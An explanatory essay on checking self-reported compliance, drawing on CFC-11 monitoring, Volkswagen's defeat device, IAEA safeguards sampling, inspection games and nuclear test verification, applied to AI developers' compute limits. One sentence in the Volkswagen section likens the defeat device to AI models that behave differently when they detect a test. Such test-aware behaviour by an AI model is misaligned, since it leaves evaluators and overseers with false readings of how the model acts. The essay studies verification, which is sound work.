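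*New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, describes widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers, mainly in the area the emissions came from. This evidence came from investigators on the ground, since air samples could not provide it. The producers were also hiding from their own government, so the officials who submitted the near-zero reports may have made an honest mistake.

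Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes in 2019, back to the level before 2013. The exposure in May 2018 probably helped, but some production may already have been winding down. Chipperfield and colleagues report that eastern China's emissions of two gases associated with making CFC-11 dropped around 2016 and 2017.

It took five years for the measurements to lead to a public finding. By 2019 the excess was between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how much the old foam should have released. The parties to the treaty have yet to close the gaps in monitoring. In July 2026 they were still discussing regional stations, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). They had also asked for more analysis of HFC-23, another gas whose reported and measured emissions differ.

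### True figures that defeat the purpose

The Montreal Protocol also has a problem that honest reporting would not solve. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories turn into other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. The paper projects that 3.6 per cent will escape over the rest of the century. That could delay the recovery of the ozone layer in the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. Chipperfield and colleagues put the global delay from the unexpected CFC-11 at 0.4 to 1.3 years. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, but the lawful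 exemption seems likely to do more harm than the CFC-11 violation.

Reported figures can misstate compliance even when every figure is true. One way this happens is *gaming*, which means improving an indicator without doing what the commitment was for. SSTI's *Gaming the System* (2011) describes what happened when the US Environmental Protection Agency scored its ten districts on the number of enforcement actions they completed. Each action counted the same, so the districts pursued small matters such as asbestos removal and ignored the big polluters. An auditor who checked the counts would have found nothing wrong. SSTI takes the example from a policy paper and gives no figures, so it shows how gaming works but not how much harm it did.

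The British economist Charles Goodhart described a similar effect in monetary policy in 1975, writing that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. *Goodhart's law* now usually means, more broadly, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Before anyone scored the districts, the number of actions was probably a passable sign of how hard a district worked. The score gave each district a reason to find the easiest action that still counted.

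In Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 *multitask model*, an agent divides its effort between several tasks, and another party can measure some of them better than others. A strong reward for the measurable task then draws effort away from the rest.

As a simplified example, suppose developer A has ten weeks for a safety project. It spends *m* weeks running tests, at ten a week, and the remaining 10 − *m* weeks investigating the failures they reveal. Testing and investigation are each useless without the other, so the value of the project is *m* × (10 − *m*). Rival B can count the tests but cannot tell how carefully A investigates. A cares about the value of the project and also gets a reward *r*, such as a better public rating, for each week of testing. It therefore maximises *m*(10 − *m*) + *rm*, which gives *m* = 5 + *r*/2.

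| Reward per week of testing | Weeks testing | Weeks investigating | Tests reported | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 70 | 21 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The number of tests doubles from the top row to the bottom row, while the value falls to zero. A modest reward does only modest harm, though the popular wording of Goodhart's law obscures this.

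If B could also measure the investigations and rewarded both tasks equally, A would earn the same reward however it divided the ten weeks, and would go back to splitting them evenly. When B cannot measure the investigations, Holmström and Milgrom suggest that it may be better to weaken the reward for the measurable task, or to drop it. That advice depends on A already caring somewhat about safety. A company that doesn't care will do neither task without a reward, and then B may have to settle for tests, provided they are worth something on their own.

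### Volkswagen on the test bench and on the road

Car makers that sell in the United States must keep each model's emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, below a legal limit. In the official test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The instruments are accurate, but the manufacturer knows the pattern in advance and writes the software that controls the engine.

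In 2013 a team at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, around California carrying portable instruments. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the other by a factor of 5 to 20. Both had passed in the laboratory with emissions at half the limit or less. The engines were already warm on the road, which should have made the cars cleaner than in a test that includes a cold start.

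The team tested only three cars and drew no conclusions about other vehicles. The third car, from another manufacturer, stayed within the limit except on hilly rural roads, where it exceeded it about tenfold. It used the same kind of exhaust treatment as one of the Volkswagens, so the technology was evidently capable of much better results than that Volkswagen achieved.

The road tests revealed a gap but did not explain it. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. On 3 September 2015, nearly 16 months after the report, its engineers admitted to California's regulator that the cars contained a "defeat device", according to the timeline in Thiruvengadam (2019). The device was software that recognised the official test and turned the emission controls fully on only during that test. Every laboratory reading had been accurate for a car under test but badly wrong for the same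 car in traffic. AI models that behave differently when they detect a test pose the same problem.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the tests to show European lawmakers that diesels could be clean, and nobody had set out to catch Volkswagen. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the project's funding at about US$69,000, a tiny fraction of what the finding cost Volkswagen.

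Researchers also measured emissions on the road to check the recall repairs. Bishop's *On-Road NOx Emissions Evaluation of the Repair Effectiveness for Recalled Volkswagen Group* found that nitrogen oxide emissions were 83 per cent lower after the recall, and 91 per cent lower among fully repaired cars.

### What independent measurement requires

Independent measurement works only if the activity leaves a trace that the reporting party does not control. CFC-11 drifts across borders, and anyone can buy a car and test it on the road. The hours that a company's researchers spend on safety leave no comparable trace.

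Computation leaves a trace in electricity use. Suppose A's 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts when busy and 40 when idle, and A declares that they were idle for half of the quarter. The data centre should then have averaged 90 megawatts. If the electricity company's meter shows an average of 130, the chips were busy 90 per cent of the time and A's declaration is wrong.

The meter cannot show whether the extra work was a secret training run or a rush of customers. The CFC-11 researchers faced the same difficulty, because outside measurements often capture a quantity related to the promised one. B needs a model to estimate the promised quantity from the measurement, and A can challenge that model. Here, A might answer that its idle chips draw more power than B assumes. The parties can reduce such disputes by agreeing in advance on how much power busy and idle chips draw.

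An outside measurement may also cover more than the party being assessed. Air samples from remote sites measured the whole world's CFC-11 emissions and gave only a rough indication that the increase came from eastern Asia. Measurements from stations closer to the source narrowed the origin to eastern China, but not to particular factories. B would have a similar problem if several companies shared the metered building. Test drives have the opposite problem, because they identify the vehicle model precisely but provide little information about models that nobody drove.

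B should also keep A from predicting the conditions of measurement. West Virginia's tests had an advantage over the laboratory's because the software had no rule for recognising a drive up a mountain road as a test. The instruments themselves were no better for this purpose.

### Were these cases chosen because they failed?

A sceptic could object that scandals are a poor sample of reported figures. People remember Volkswagen because it cheated, and researchers have little reason to write up a company whose figures were right. Someone who studied only scandals would conclude that nearly every report is false.

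The objection is correct about frequency. The Volkswagen and CFC-11 cases show that certain failures are possible and how they come about, but not how common they are.

Studies that covered a whole group without knowing who had misreported are less likely to exaggerate how common misreporting is. Greenstone and colleagues compared cities across China and found that many showed no clear jump in reported pollution when monitoring was automated. Lim and colleagues included every country that was rewarded for vaccinating more children, and eight of them had reported too few. An experiment in Gujarat, India, avoided the selection problem by randomly assigning factories to different rules for pollution audits. Even these studies concern settings where somebody already suspected trouble, so their rates should not be applied to other groups, such as AI developers.

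### Reports that held up

Some self-reports have matched independent measurements. Montzka and colleagues mention that American CFC emissions, as measured in the air, declined from 2008 to 2014 in line with the country's inventories. They also found the major gases CFC-12 and CFC-113 declining much as reported production implied. That agreement now looks weaker, because Chipperfield and colleagues later noted that CFC-12 emissions had fallen more slowly after 2010 than before, and *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* points to further production missing from the reports.

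School enrolment is a better comparison because the same kind of report was accurate in some places but not in others. Justin Sandefur and Amanda Glassman compared official enrolment figures with 46 household surveys from 21 African countries. They write in the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* that the official figures overstated the growth in enrolment by about a third, or 3.1 percentage points. They found no such bias outside Africa. Some African countries' figures were also sound. According to Quartz's *The infrastructure Africa really needs is better data reporting*, 15 of the 21 countries overstated enrolment.

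The way schools are funded seems to explain much of the difference between official and survey figures. Many African governments abolished school fees and instead paid schools a grant for each pupil. Before the change, the figures differed by only 2.4 percentage points. Afterwards the gap grew by roughly 10 points. The grants gave schools a reason to invent pupils that they didn't have when they relied on fees.

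This is stronger evidence than a comparison between countries, since it follows the same school systems through a change in incentives. It isn't conclusive, because abolishing fees also brought in many new pupils at once, and overwhelmed schools may have kept worse records.

Sandefur and Glassman (2015) argue in *The Political Economy of Bad Data* that governments misreported vaccinations to their donors, whereas schools misled governments about enrolment. The distinction matters to a reviewing party because a minister or chief executive can sign a false declaration in good faith if the budgets of the departments below depend on the numbers they report.

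A country's capacity to keep records affects the accuracy of its reported figures, as do financial rewards. In Dolan and MacNeil's data, official vaccination coverage exceeded survey coverage by 27 to 34 points in low-income countries but by 8 to 15 points in the richest group they studied. The gap was about the same for vaccines that earned no reward, so weak record-keeping or a more general pressure to look good must explain part of it.

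Self-reports therefore deserve more trust when nobody in the reporting chain gains from a higher or lower number and the people counting have the means to count properly. Routine outside measurement may also help, as with American CFC emissions, but one inventory that matched the measurements is weak evidence of that. An AI developer has ample means to count its own compute. Whether it gains from reporting a particular number depends on the consequences other parties have attached to that number, but a developer that has publicly promised to stay below a limit already has a reason to report a low one.

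## How much checking is needed to catch or deter a false report?

If A has a reason to report a low figure, B will want to check A's records. Checking all of them would be expensive and would expose more of A's secrets than necessary. B therefore needs to know what chance a limited check has of finding a false entry, and how high that chance must be to make cheating not worthwhile for A.

### Checking a random sample

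Suppose A declares 1,000 computing jobs in a quarter and 50 of the entries are false. B draws 50 entries at random and compares each with the underlying logs. The chance that the first entry is true is 950/1,000. If it is, the chance that the second is true is 949/999, and so on down to 901/951 for the last. Multiplying the 50 fractions gives a chance of about 0.07 that all the drawn entries are true, so B has about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. If only one of the 1,000 entries is false, the chance of finding it is 50/1,000, or 5 per cent.

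In its glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA (2022) gives a formula for the number of items to check, *n*:

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*)), rounded up

*N* is the number of items on the list, *D* is the number of false ones, and *β* is the chance of missing them all that the inspectors are willing to accept. The agency commonly aims for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent. For A's 1,000 entries, B would need this many checks:

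| False entries | Checks for 20% detection | Checks for 50% | Checks for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 14 | 46 |
| 10 | 23 | 67 | 206 |
| 5 | 44 | 130 | 370 |
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 900 |

The length of the list hardly affects the number of checks needed if the share of false entries stays the same. With 5,000 false entries among 100,000, B needs 47 checks for a 90 per cent chance of detection, only one more than in the top row.

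B does not know how many entries are false, so it has to start from the smallest violation it wants to catch. For the IAEA this is 8 kg of plutonium, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. If a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg each, a state has to empty at least four to get 8 kg. With *D* set to 4, inspectors have to check 88 containers for a 90 per cent chance of detection.

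The state could instead take 100 grams from each of 80 containers. Checking six containers is then enough, but inspectors have to notice that a container is 5 per cent short. According to Nuclear Engineering International, instruments that leave the material intact have an uncertainty of 1 to 10 per cent, and getting below 1 per cent usually means sending some of the material to a laboratory. The IAEA therefore runs quick tests on many items to find empty containers and precise tests on a few to find small shortages.

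The same distinction applies to A's logs. If B's staff recognise a false entry only half the time, the 93 per cent in the first example drops to about 72 per cent.

A's promise is hard to check by sampling because it limits each training run, so a single false entry can conceal the whole violation. B could examine every large job and sample the small ones, but this would fail if B relied on A's own figures for size, because A would list the forbidden run as small. B needs to sort the jobs by something A cannot easily falsify, perhaps the electricity use of the building where they ran. Repeated checks also help. If A hides one run every quarter and B samples 50 of 1,000 entries each time, B has a 46 per cent chance of catching A at least once in three years.

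All these figures apply to checks that A cannot prepare for. A state that knows which store the inspectors will visit can borrow material from another store to replace what is missing. The IAEA sometimes inspects several sites at once to prevent this.

### Balancing the books

A sample tests entries one at a time. The IAEA also tests whether a plant's entries add up, by calculating the *material unaccounted for*:

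opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and ends with 512 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for.

When the material comes as countable items, the records should match the count exactly, and any difference calls for an investigation. Powders and liquids are harder to check because every measurement has some error, so the books rarely balance exactly even when the operator reports honestly. Inspectors therefore have to choose how large a difference should trigger an alarm.

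Suppose the measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard error of *σ*. Inspectors set the alarm at 1.645*σ* to limit false alarms to 5 per cent of honest balances. If *M* kilograms are really missing, the alarm sounds with probability Φ(*M*/*σ* − 1.645), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

With a standard error of 2 kg, the alarm level is 3.3 kg, and a loss of 8 kg triggers it about 99 per cent of the time. With a standard error of 5 kg, the alarm level rises to 8.2 kg, more than the 8 kg lost, and the probability of detection falls to about 48 per cent. The IAEA generally wants fewer false alarms than these alarm levels produce, and mentions a rate of 1 per cent as an example. At that rate, the two detection probabilities fall to about 95 and 23 per cent.

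This method works least well in large plants. For plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects a standard error of about 1 per cent, based on operating experience up to the 1970s. If that is 1 per cent of the plutonium handled between two stocktakings, the standard error is 2 kg for a plant handling 200 kg and 80 kg for one handling 8,000 kg. In the larger plant, a theft of 8 kg sets off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, barely more often than when nothing is stolen.

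More frequent stocktaking makes a single large theft easier to detect, since less material passes through between counts. A thief can respond by taking smaller amounts over several periods. If 2 kg disappears in each of four periods, and each balance has a standard error of 2 kg, each balance has a 26 per cent chance of raising the alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one alarm across the four periods is about 70 per cent, but an honest plant would also have a 19 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

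Inspectors can use the balance to detect a theft when the thief leaves the books alone and hopes the loss will pass for measurement error. But if the thief overstates the closing stock by 8 kg, the books balance, and inspectors can find the fraud only by measuring a sample of the containers. They also have to check what the plant writes off as waste, since an operator can hide a shortage with false write-offs. In compute accounting, chip-hours that A attributes to hardware faults would need the same scrutiny.

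### When cheating stops paying

A detection probability of 48 per cent sounds poor, but it may be enough to deter A. Suppose a violation is worth *g* to A if B misses it and costs A *L* if B detects it, while compliance is worth zero. If B detects violations with probability *p*, A can expect

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*

from cheating. This is zero or less when *p* is at least *g*/(*g* + *L*). Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for a state that has signed an arms control treaty.

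A heavier penalty can substantially reduce the checking B needs. If the violation is worth 10 to A and A would lose 40 if detected, B needs a detection probability of 20 per cent. If A would lose only 10, B needs 50 per cent. In the sampling example with five false entries, B would need 44 checks in the first case and 130 in the second.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they make honesty less attractive. If an honest A faces a 5 per cent chance of a false accusation that would reduce its payoff by 20, its expected payoff from complying is −1 instead of zero. The required detection probability then rises from 20 to 22 per cent. The effect is small here, but it grows with the number of false alarms and the harm each does.

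In practice, *g* and *L* are guesses. The IAEA describes deterrence as essentially impossible to quantify, and says only that it should increase with the agency's ability to detect violations. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing whether a change in *g* or *L* calls for more or less checking than for setting an exact percentage.

### The inspection game

So far B's level of checking has been fixed, but B actually decides how much to check and would rather not pay for inspections that find nothing. Game theorists began studying this problem in the 1960s for arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

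In a simple version, B loses 2 by inspecting and 50 if a violation goes undetected. An inspection always exposes a violation, and a violation that B detects does B no further harm.

| | A complies | A cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **B inspects** | A gets 0, B gets −2 | A gets −40, B gets −2 |
| **B does not inspect** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets −50 |

No cell of this table is stable. If A complies, B saves money by not inspecting. If B doesn't inspect, A cheats. If A cheats, B inspects, and if B inspects, A complies.

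The game does have a *mixed equilibrium*, in which both sides act at random and neither can do better by changing its odds. B must inspect with a probability *p* that leaves A nothing to gain on average from cheating, so 10 × (1 − *p*) − 40 × *p* = 0 and *p* is 20 per cent. A must cheat with a probability *q* that makes B's average loss from skipping an inspection, 50*q*, equal to the inspection's cost of 2, so *q* is 4 per cent.

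In this equilibrium, A still cheats 4 per cent of the time if the penalty rises from 40 to 90, because B responds by halving its inspections to 10 per cent. Only B's own costs affect how often A cheats. If an inspection costs 1 instead of 2, cheating falls to 2 per cent.

Ticket inspection on Munich's public transport partly tests the inspection model. A passenger gains nothing by dodging the fare when the chance of an inspection multiplied by the fine equals the fare. Avenhaus reports that the actual inspection rate was close to the rate that meets this condition. But the model also predicts that fines will just cover the cost of inspections, and in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. One explanation Avenhaus gives is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time.

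B can do better if it announces its inspection rate and is bound to keep to it. If B commits to inspecting 21 per cent of the time, A's best choice is to comply, and B's average loss is 0.42 instead of 2. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, finds the same advantage when an inspector has to spread a limited number of inspections over many periods. But once A complies, B is tempted to skip inspections to save money. An independent inspectorate with its own budget, or a public random draw, would make the commitment easier to believe.

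A fixed quota of visits is a weak way to commit to checking. Suppose the agreement allows the checker, B, one visit a year, the assessed party, A, can see when it takes place, and the gain from cheating equals the penalty. With *n* months left, B's best plan in von Stengel's model is to visit in the current month with probability 1/(*n* + 1), which is 1/13 in January and, if no visit has taken place, 1/12 in February. A therefore runs a very small risk in January and none after the visit. If B instead made an independent random draw every month, no month would be safe, but neither side would know in advance how many visits there would be.

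Arms control officials have often objected that such models treat a state as a potential cheat even after it has ratified a treaty. The models do not predict that it will cheat, and Avenhaus answers that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what it would get by cheating.

### Sites and records that A never declared

All of these calculations fail if A leaves a whole data centre off its list, because neither a sample nor a balance can reveal something that was never recorded. Deterrence depends on the detection probability for the violation A would actually choose. If B would detect 90 per cent of false entries but only 5 per cent of hidden data centres, A will weigh its gain against the 5 per cent chance of detection, and raising the 90 per cent to 99 will not deter A from hiding a data centre.

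This is how Iraq's secret weapons programme escaped the IAEA before 1991. The agency lacked a good way to look for undeclared nuclear material, although its agreements covered it. A comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard type for states without nuclear weapons, covers all the nuclear material a state is obliged to place under safeguards, declared or not.

In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency began a reform called Programme 93+2. The agency could take some of the proposed steps under its existing powers, but others needed new legal authority from each state, which led to the model *Additional Protocol* in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must give inspectors wider access and report on more of its nuclear industry, including its uranium mines, which ordinary safeguards procedures do not cover.

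Some methods can reveal activities that the state did not mention, because they do not start from the state's own list. Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloth, and laboratories then analyse individual particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Even under the protocol, the agency may not collect air, water or soil samples across a wide area until its governing board has approved the method and the arrangements for using it.

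The IAEA also works out the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb. One route is to divert declared spent fuel, extract the plutonium secretly at a declared plant and turn it into metal at a hidden site. Each step gives inspectors another chance to detect the attempt. If they had an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing each of the three steps, they would detect the attempt 49 per cent of the time. But the 20 per cent would be a judgement, since no sampling formula applies to hidden sites.

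The Additional Protocol is voluntary. Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic 45 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force, and that the IAEA drew conclusions only about their declared nuclear material.

### Lighter penalties for owning up

The reporting party often knows about a violation long before anyone else does, and B can try to make it worthwhile for A to come forward. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) is the standard analysis. In its model, an authority examines people with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *s* on the violators it finds, so a violator who keeps quiet faces an expected penalty of *ps*. If the authority charges violators who report themselves *ps* or slightly less, they have no reason to stay silent. They also have no more reason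 to break the rules than before, because the expected penalty is essentially unchanged.

The authority saves money because it does not have to examine violators that report themselves. Suppose it oversees 100 companies, *p* is 20 per cent and *s* is 50. Thirty companies would gain more than 10 from a violation, so they commit one. Without self-reporting, the authority examines 20 companies. With it, the 30 violators report themselves and pay 10 each, and the authority examines a fifth of the remaining 70, which is 14.

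If B forgives every violation that A reports, A can break the agreement whenever it likes and then confess. If the discount for reporting is too small, A will keep quiet and hope that B doesn't find the violation. The right discount shrinks as B's evidence grows. If A reports a violation when B has a 20 per cent chance of finding it, A should receive a fifth of the full penalty. If A waits until B has enough evidence to make discovery 90 per cent likely, A should receive nine-tenths.

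Kaplow and Shavell show that the argument also applies to accidents, as when a company takes precautions against a leak and reports one that happens anyway. This is probably the more useful case for A and B, because a hardware fault might push a run over the limit against A's wishes, and B would want to hear about it.

Violators may still stay silent because they underestimate the chance of discovery, or know that it is unusually low in their own case. Some don't realise they have broken a rule. Kaplow and Shavell also thought that the discounts offered in practice were often too small to encourage much reporting.

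The US Environmental Protection Agency waives or reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile moved enforcement resources away from companies that disclosed, and the results suggest that this shift was justified.

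Disclosure may not have caused the improvement, since a company that reports its own violations may already have decided to clean up. This matters less to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, because disclosure can be a reliable sign of good conduct without causing it. It would matter if regulators promised lighter inspection to every company that disclosed something, because a careless company could then qualify by reporting a minor paperwork error.

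An earlier version of the study gives some grounds for that worry. Accidents that released toxic pollution declined, on average, at facilities that had committed to police themselves. But Toffel and Short found strong evidence of this only among facilities with clean records, and none among those with a history of problems. So B would be unwise to reduce its checks on A because of a confession alone, at least until A has built a record that B has verified.

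### What if there is no penalty?

The deterrence formula and the case for self-reporting both depend on a penalty. Kaplow and Shavell assume an authority that can examine anyone it chooses and fine violators up to everything they own. Two companies bound only by a voluntary promise to each other have no such authority above them. If B exposes a violation by A, A might lose customers or its reputation, but it might lose very little.

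If *L* is zero, *g*/(*g* + *L*) equals 1, so B would have to detect every violation. This formula assumes that A loses its gain when caught. An illegal stockpile can be destroyed, but a company that has trained a forbidden model may keep the model, or at least what its engineers learned from it. If A keeps the whole gain, cheating is worth *g* − *pL*, and B needs a detection probability of at least *g*/*L*. The table shows the detection probability B needs when the violation is worth 10.

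| Penalty | Detection needed if A loses the gain | Detection needed if A keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 25% |
| 10 | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 67% | No level is enough |
| 0 | 100% | No level is enough |

The speed of detection therefore matters as well as its probability. The IAEA bases the frequency of its checks on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb components. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. If A can finish a training run in 30 days, a quarterly declaration may reach B two months after the model is trained.

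A and B could create their own penalty by each depositing money with a third party and forfeiting it after a proven violation. If B detects 20 per cent of violations and A would keep a gain of 10 even if caught, the deposit has to be at least 50 to deter A. For a frontier model, the gain could run to billions of dollars, and a company might refuse to tie up several times that amount.

B can also threaten to abandon its own restraint. Suppose this restraint is worth 3 to A every quarter and B would withdraw it for two years. A would then lose 24 if caught. If A would also lose its gain of 10, B needs a detection probability of 10/34, or 29 per cent, to deter it. The threat is fairly believable, because B has little reason to hold back once A has stopped doing so. But if B carries it out, B also loses the benefits of the agreement, and if the alarm was false, both companies abandon their commitments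 even though neither had broken them.

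## How can both sides take the measurement together?

False alarms are a particular risk when the reviewing party has to infer a quantity from far away. Between 1981 and 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of a limit on nuclear tests, largely because it had misjudged how the rock under Kazakhstan carries shock waves. The two countries eventually measured explosions jointly, using a procedure that both controlled.

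### How geology distorted the estimates

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test any nuclear weapon underground with a *yield*, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The agreement is usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974). Each side was to check the other from outside, with its own instruments. Seismic stations worldwide can detect an explosion of this size, so neither side could hide one, but it was hard to tell how large the explosion had been.

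Seismologists start from the magnitude, *m*, which they calculate from the height of the first waves to reach distant stations. They convert it into a yield with a formula fitted to past explosions of known size. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the formula for large explosions at the American test site in Nevada. With a correction *c* for use at other sites, it becomes

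log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × (*m* − *c*) − 4.95

In Nevada *c* is zero. Hot rock deep beneath that site absorbs much of the waves' energy, whereas the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid. The same explosion produces a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan, so *c* must be positive there to compensate. Differences in geology had already led to a large error in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an American test in Alaska with an announced yield of 80.

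In the years after 1976 the largest Soviet tests reached a magnitude of 6.2. The estimated yield depends heavily on the correction:

| Site correction *c* | Estimated yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 631 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons |

To find *c* directly, the United States needed explosions of known yield at the Soviet site, and only the Soviet Union knew those yields. American seismologists could estimate *c* indirectly, for instance from waves that travel along the surface and largely bypass the deep rock. Evernden and Marsh put it at about 0.45 for Kazakhstan, but in 1977 the US government had adopted 0.2. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), a scientific panel advising the air force chose about half the value that the data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating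 the yield of a Soviet test. The lower value made the air force less likely to miss a violation but more likely to report one that had not happened.

The Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection* reports that those who alleged cheating put the yields at 260 to 800 kilotons. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes put the seven largest tests from 1976 to 1982 close to 150 kilotons.

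Taking more readings from outside would not have resolved it. American officials described their method as accurate to a factor of two, which means that 95 per cent of readings of a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining independent types of wave reduces the random part of that spread. Three methods, each accurate to a factor of two, give a combined factor of *e*^(ln 2/√3), or about 1.5. But a wrong value of *c* shifts every reading of a Soviet test in the same direction, so averaging does not remove that error.

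Even with the right correction, some lawful tests near the limit will produce estimates above it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, reports that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could appear to exceed 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit.

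As a partial remedy, the treaty required each country, once both had ratified it, to disclose the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct part of its test sites. This data would have improved the measurements. But the US Senate held back from ratifying, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough, so the countries did not exchange the data until June 1988. Many experts doubted the value of such figures anyway, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other disclosed.

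### The Joint Verification Experiment

In December 1987 the two governments agreed to measure explosions at each other's test sites. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reports that the explosions were to have yields of 100 to 150 kilotons. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Scientists from both countries worked at both sites, and each side could use the technique it preferred.

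The Americans favoured a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and equipment on the surface records how quickly the cable gets shorter. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave.

According to a formula that the Office of Technology Assessment quotes, the shock wave from a 150-kiloton explosion travels 15.1 metres in the first millisecond, and the wave from a 200-kiloton explosion travels only 0.8 metres further. An error of one metre in the distance between cable and bomb therefore changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons, so the visitors had to be on the site to survey both holes precisely.

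According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. Soviet seismic instruments measured it at 140. The State Department declared that the test complied with the treaty. This was reasonable, because CORRTEX was accurate only to within about 30 per cent and the two results were compatible. But the United States had for years treated similar readings of Soviet tests as likely violations, and it was now allowing for measurement error in its own test.

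The US government refused to release the yield of the Soviet explosion, although a Soviet deputy foreign minister had reportedly said his side was willing.

The experiment showed that a foreign team could measure a nuclear test on the host's ground without learning too much. A White House statement of September 1988 described CORRTEX as effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). Both countries accepted detailed rules for its use, and the treaty came into force in 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought personal contact between the physicists had mattered more than the monitoring procedures, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

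The joint measurement did not show that CORRTEX was better than seismology. The Office of Technology Assessment expected seismic methods to match its accuracy, a factor of 1.3, after calibration at the Soviet site. Later evidence also favoured the Soviet side on the old charge of cheating. After a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, Sykes fitted a new formula for the Kazakh site, *m* = 4.48 + 0.79 × log₁₀(yield), which puts a 150-kiloton test at magnitude 6.2. The published yields were the Soviet Union's own, but they agreed well with readings from a seismic station in Norway.

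However, one calibration does not cover a whole test site. Ringdal (1989) found a difference of 0.13 magnitude units between two parts of the same Soviet testing area. In the Nevada formula, this difference would change the estimated yield by about 45 per cent.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the exercise was partly a way to delay a complete ban on testing. CORRTEX works only if the host announces a test and lets the visitors prepare for it, so it can't find secret tests. Neither man was neutral, since Paine worked for an environmental group that ran its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site, and van der Vink had directed the congressional study. But their best evidence comes from the other side, in a 1988 article by a former Defense Department official. He wrote that opponents of further limits regarded CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, because working on it took time away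 from pursuing a ban.

### Dividing control of a measurement

The rules for later tests fill a long protocol of 1990 to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. They divide almost every step between the host and the visitors:

| Step | What the host does | What the visitors do |
|---|---|---|
| Second hole | Drills it | Survey it and take away rock samples |
| Cables | Watches the installation | Bring and install their own |
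| Recording cabin | Adds its seal | Add their seal; both sides must be present to open it |
| Photographs | Takes them, normally with its own cameras | Choose the subject and ask for retakes |
| Data | Picks one of two identical copies | Make both copies and keep the other |

The rule about copies helps keep both sides honest. If the visitors had hidden something extra on the copy they meant to keep, the host might choose that copy and find it. Both sides also keep the same readings, so neither can later produce different ones.

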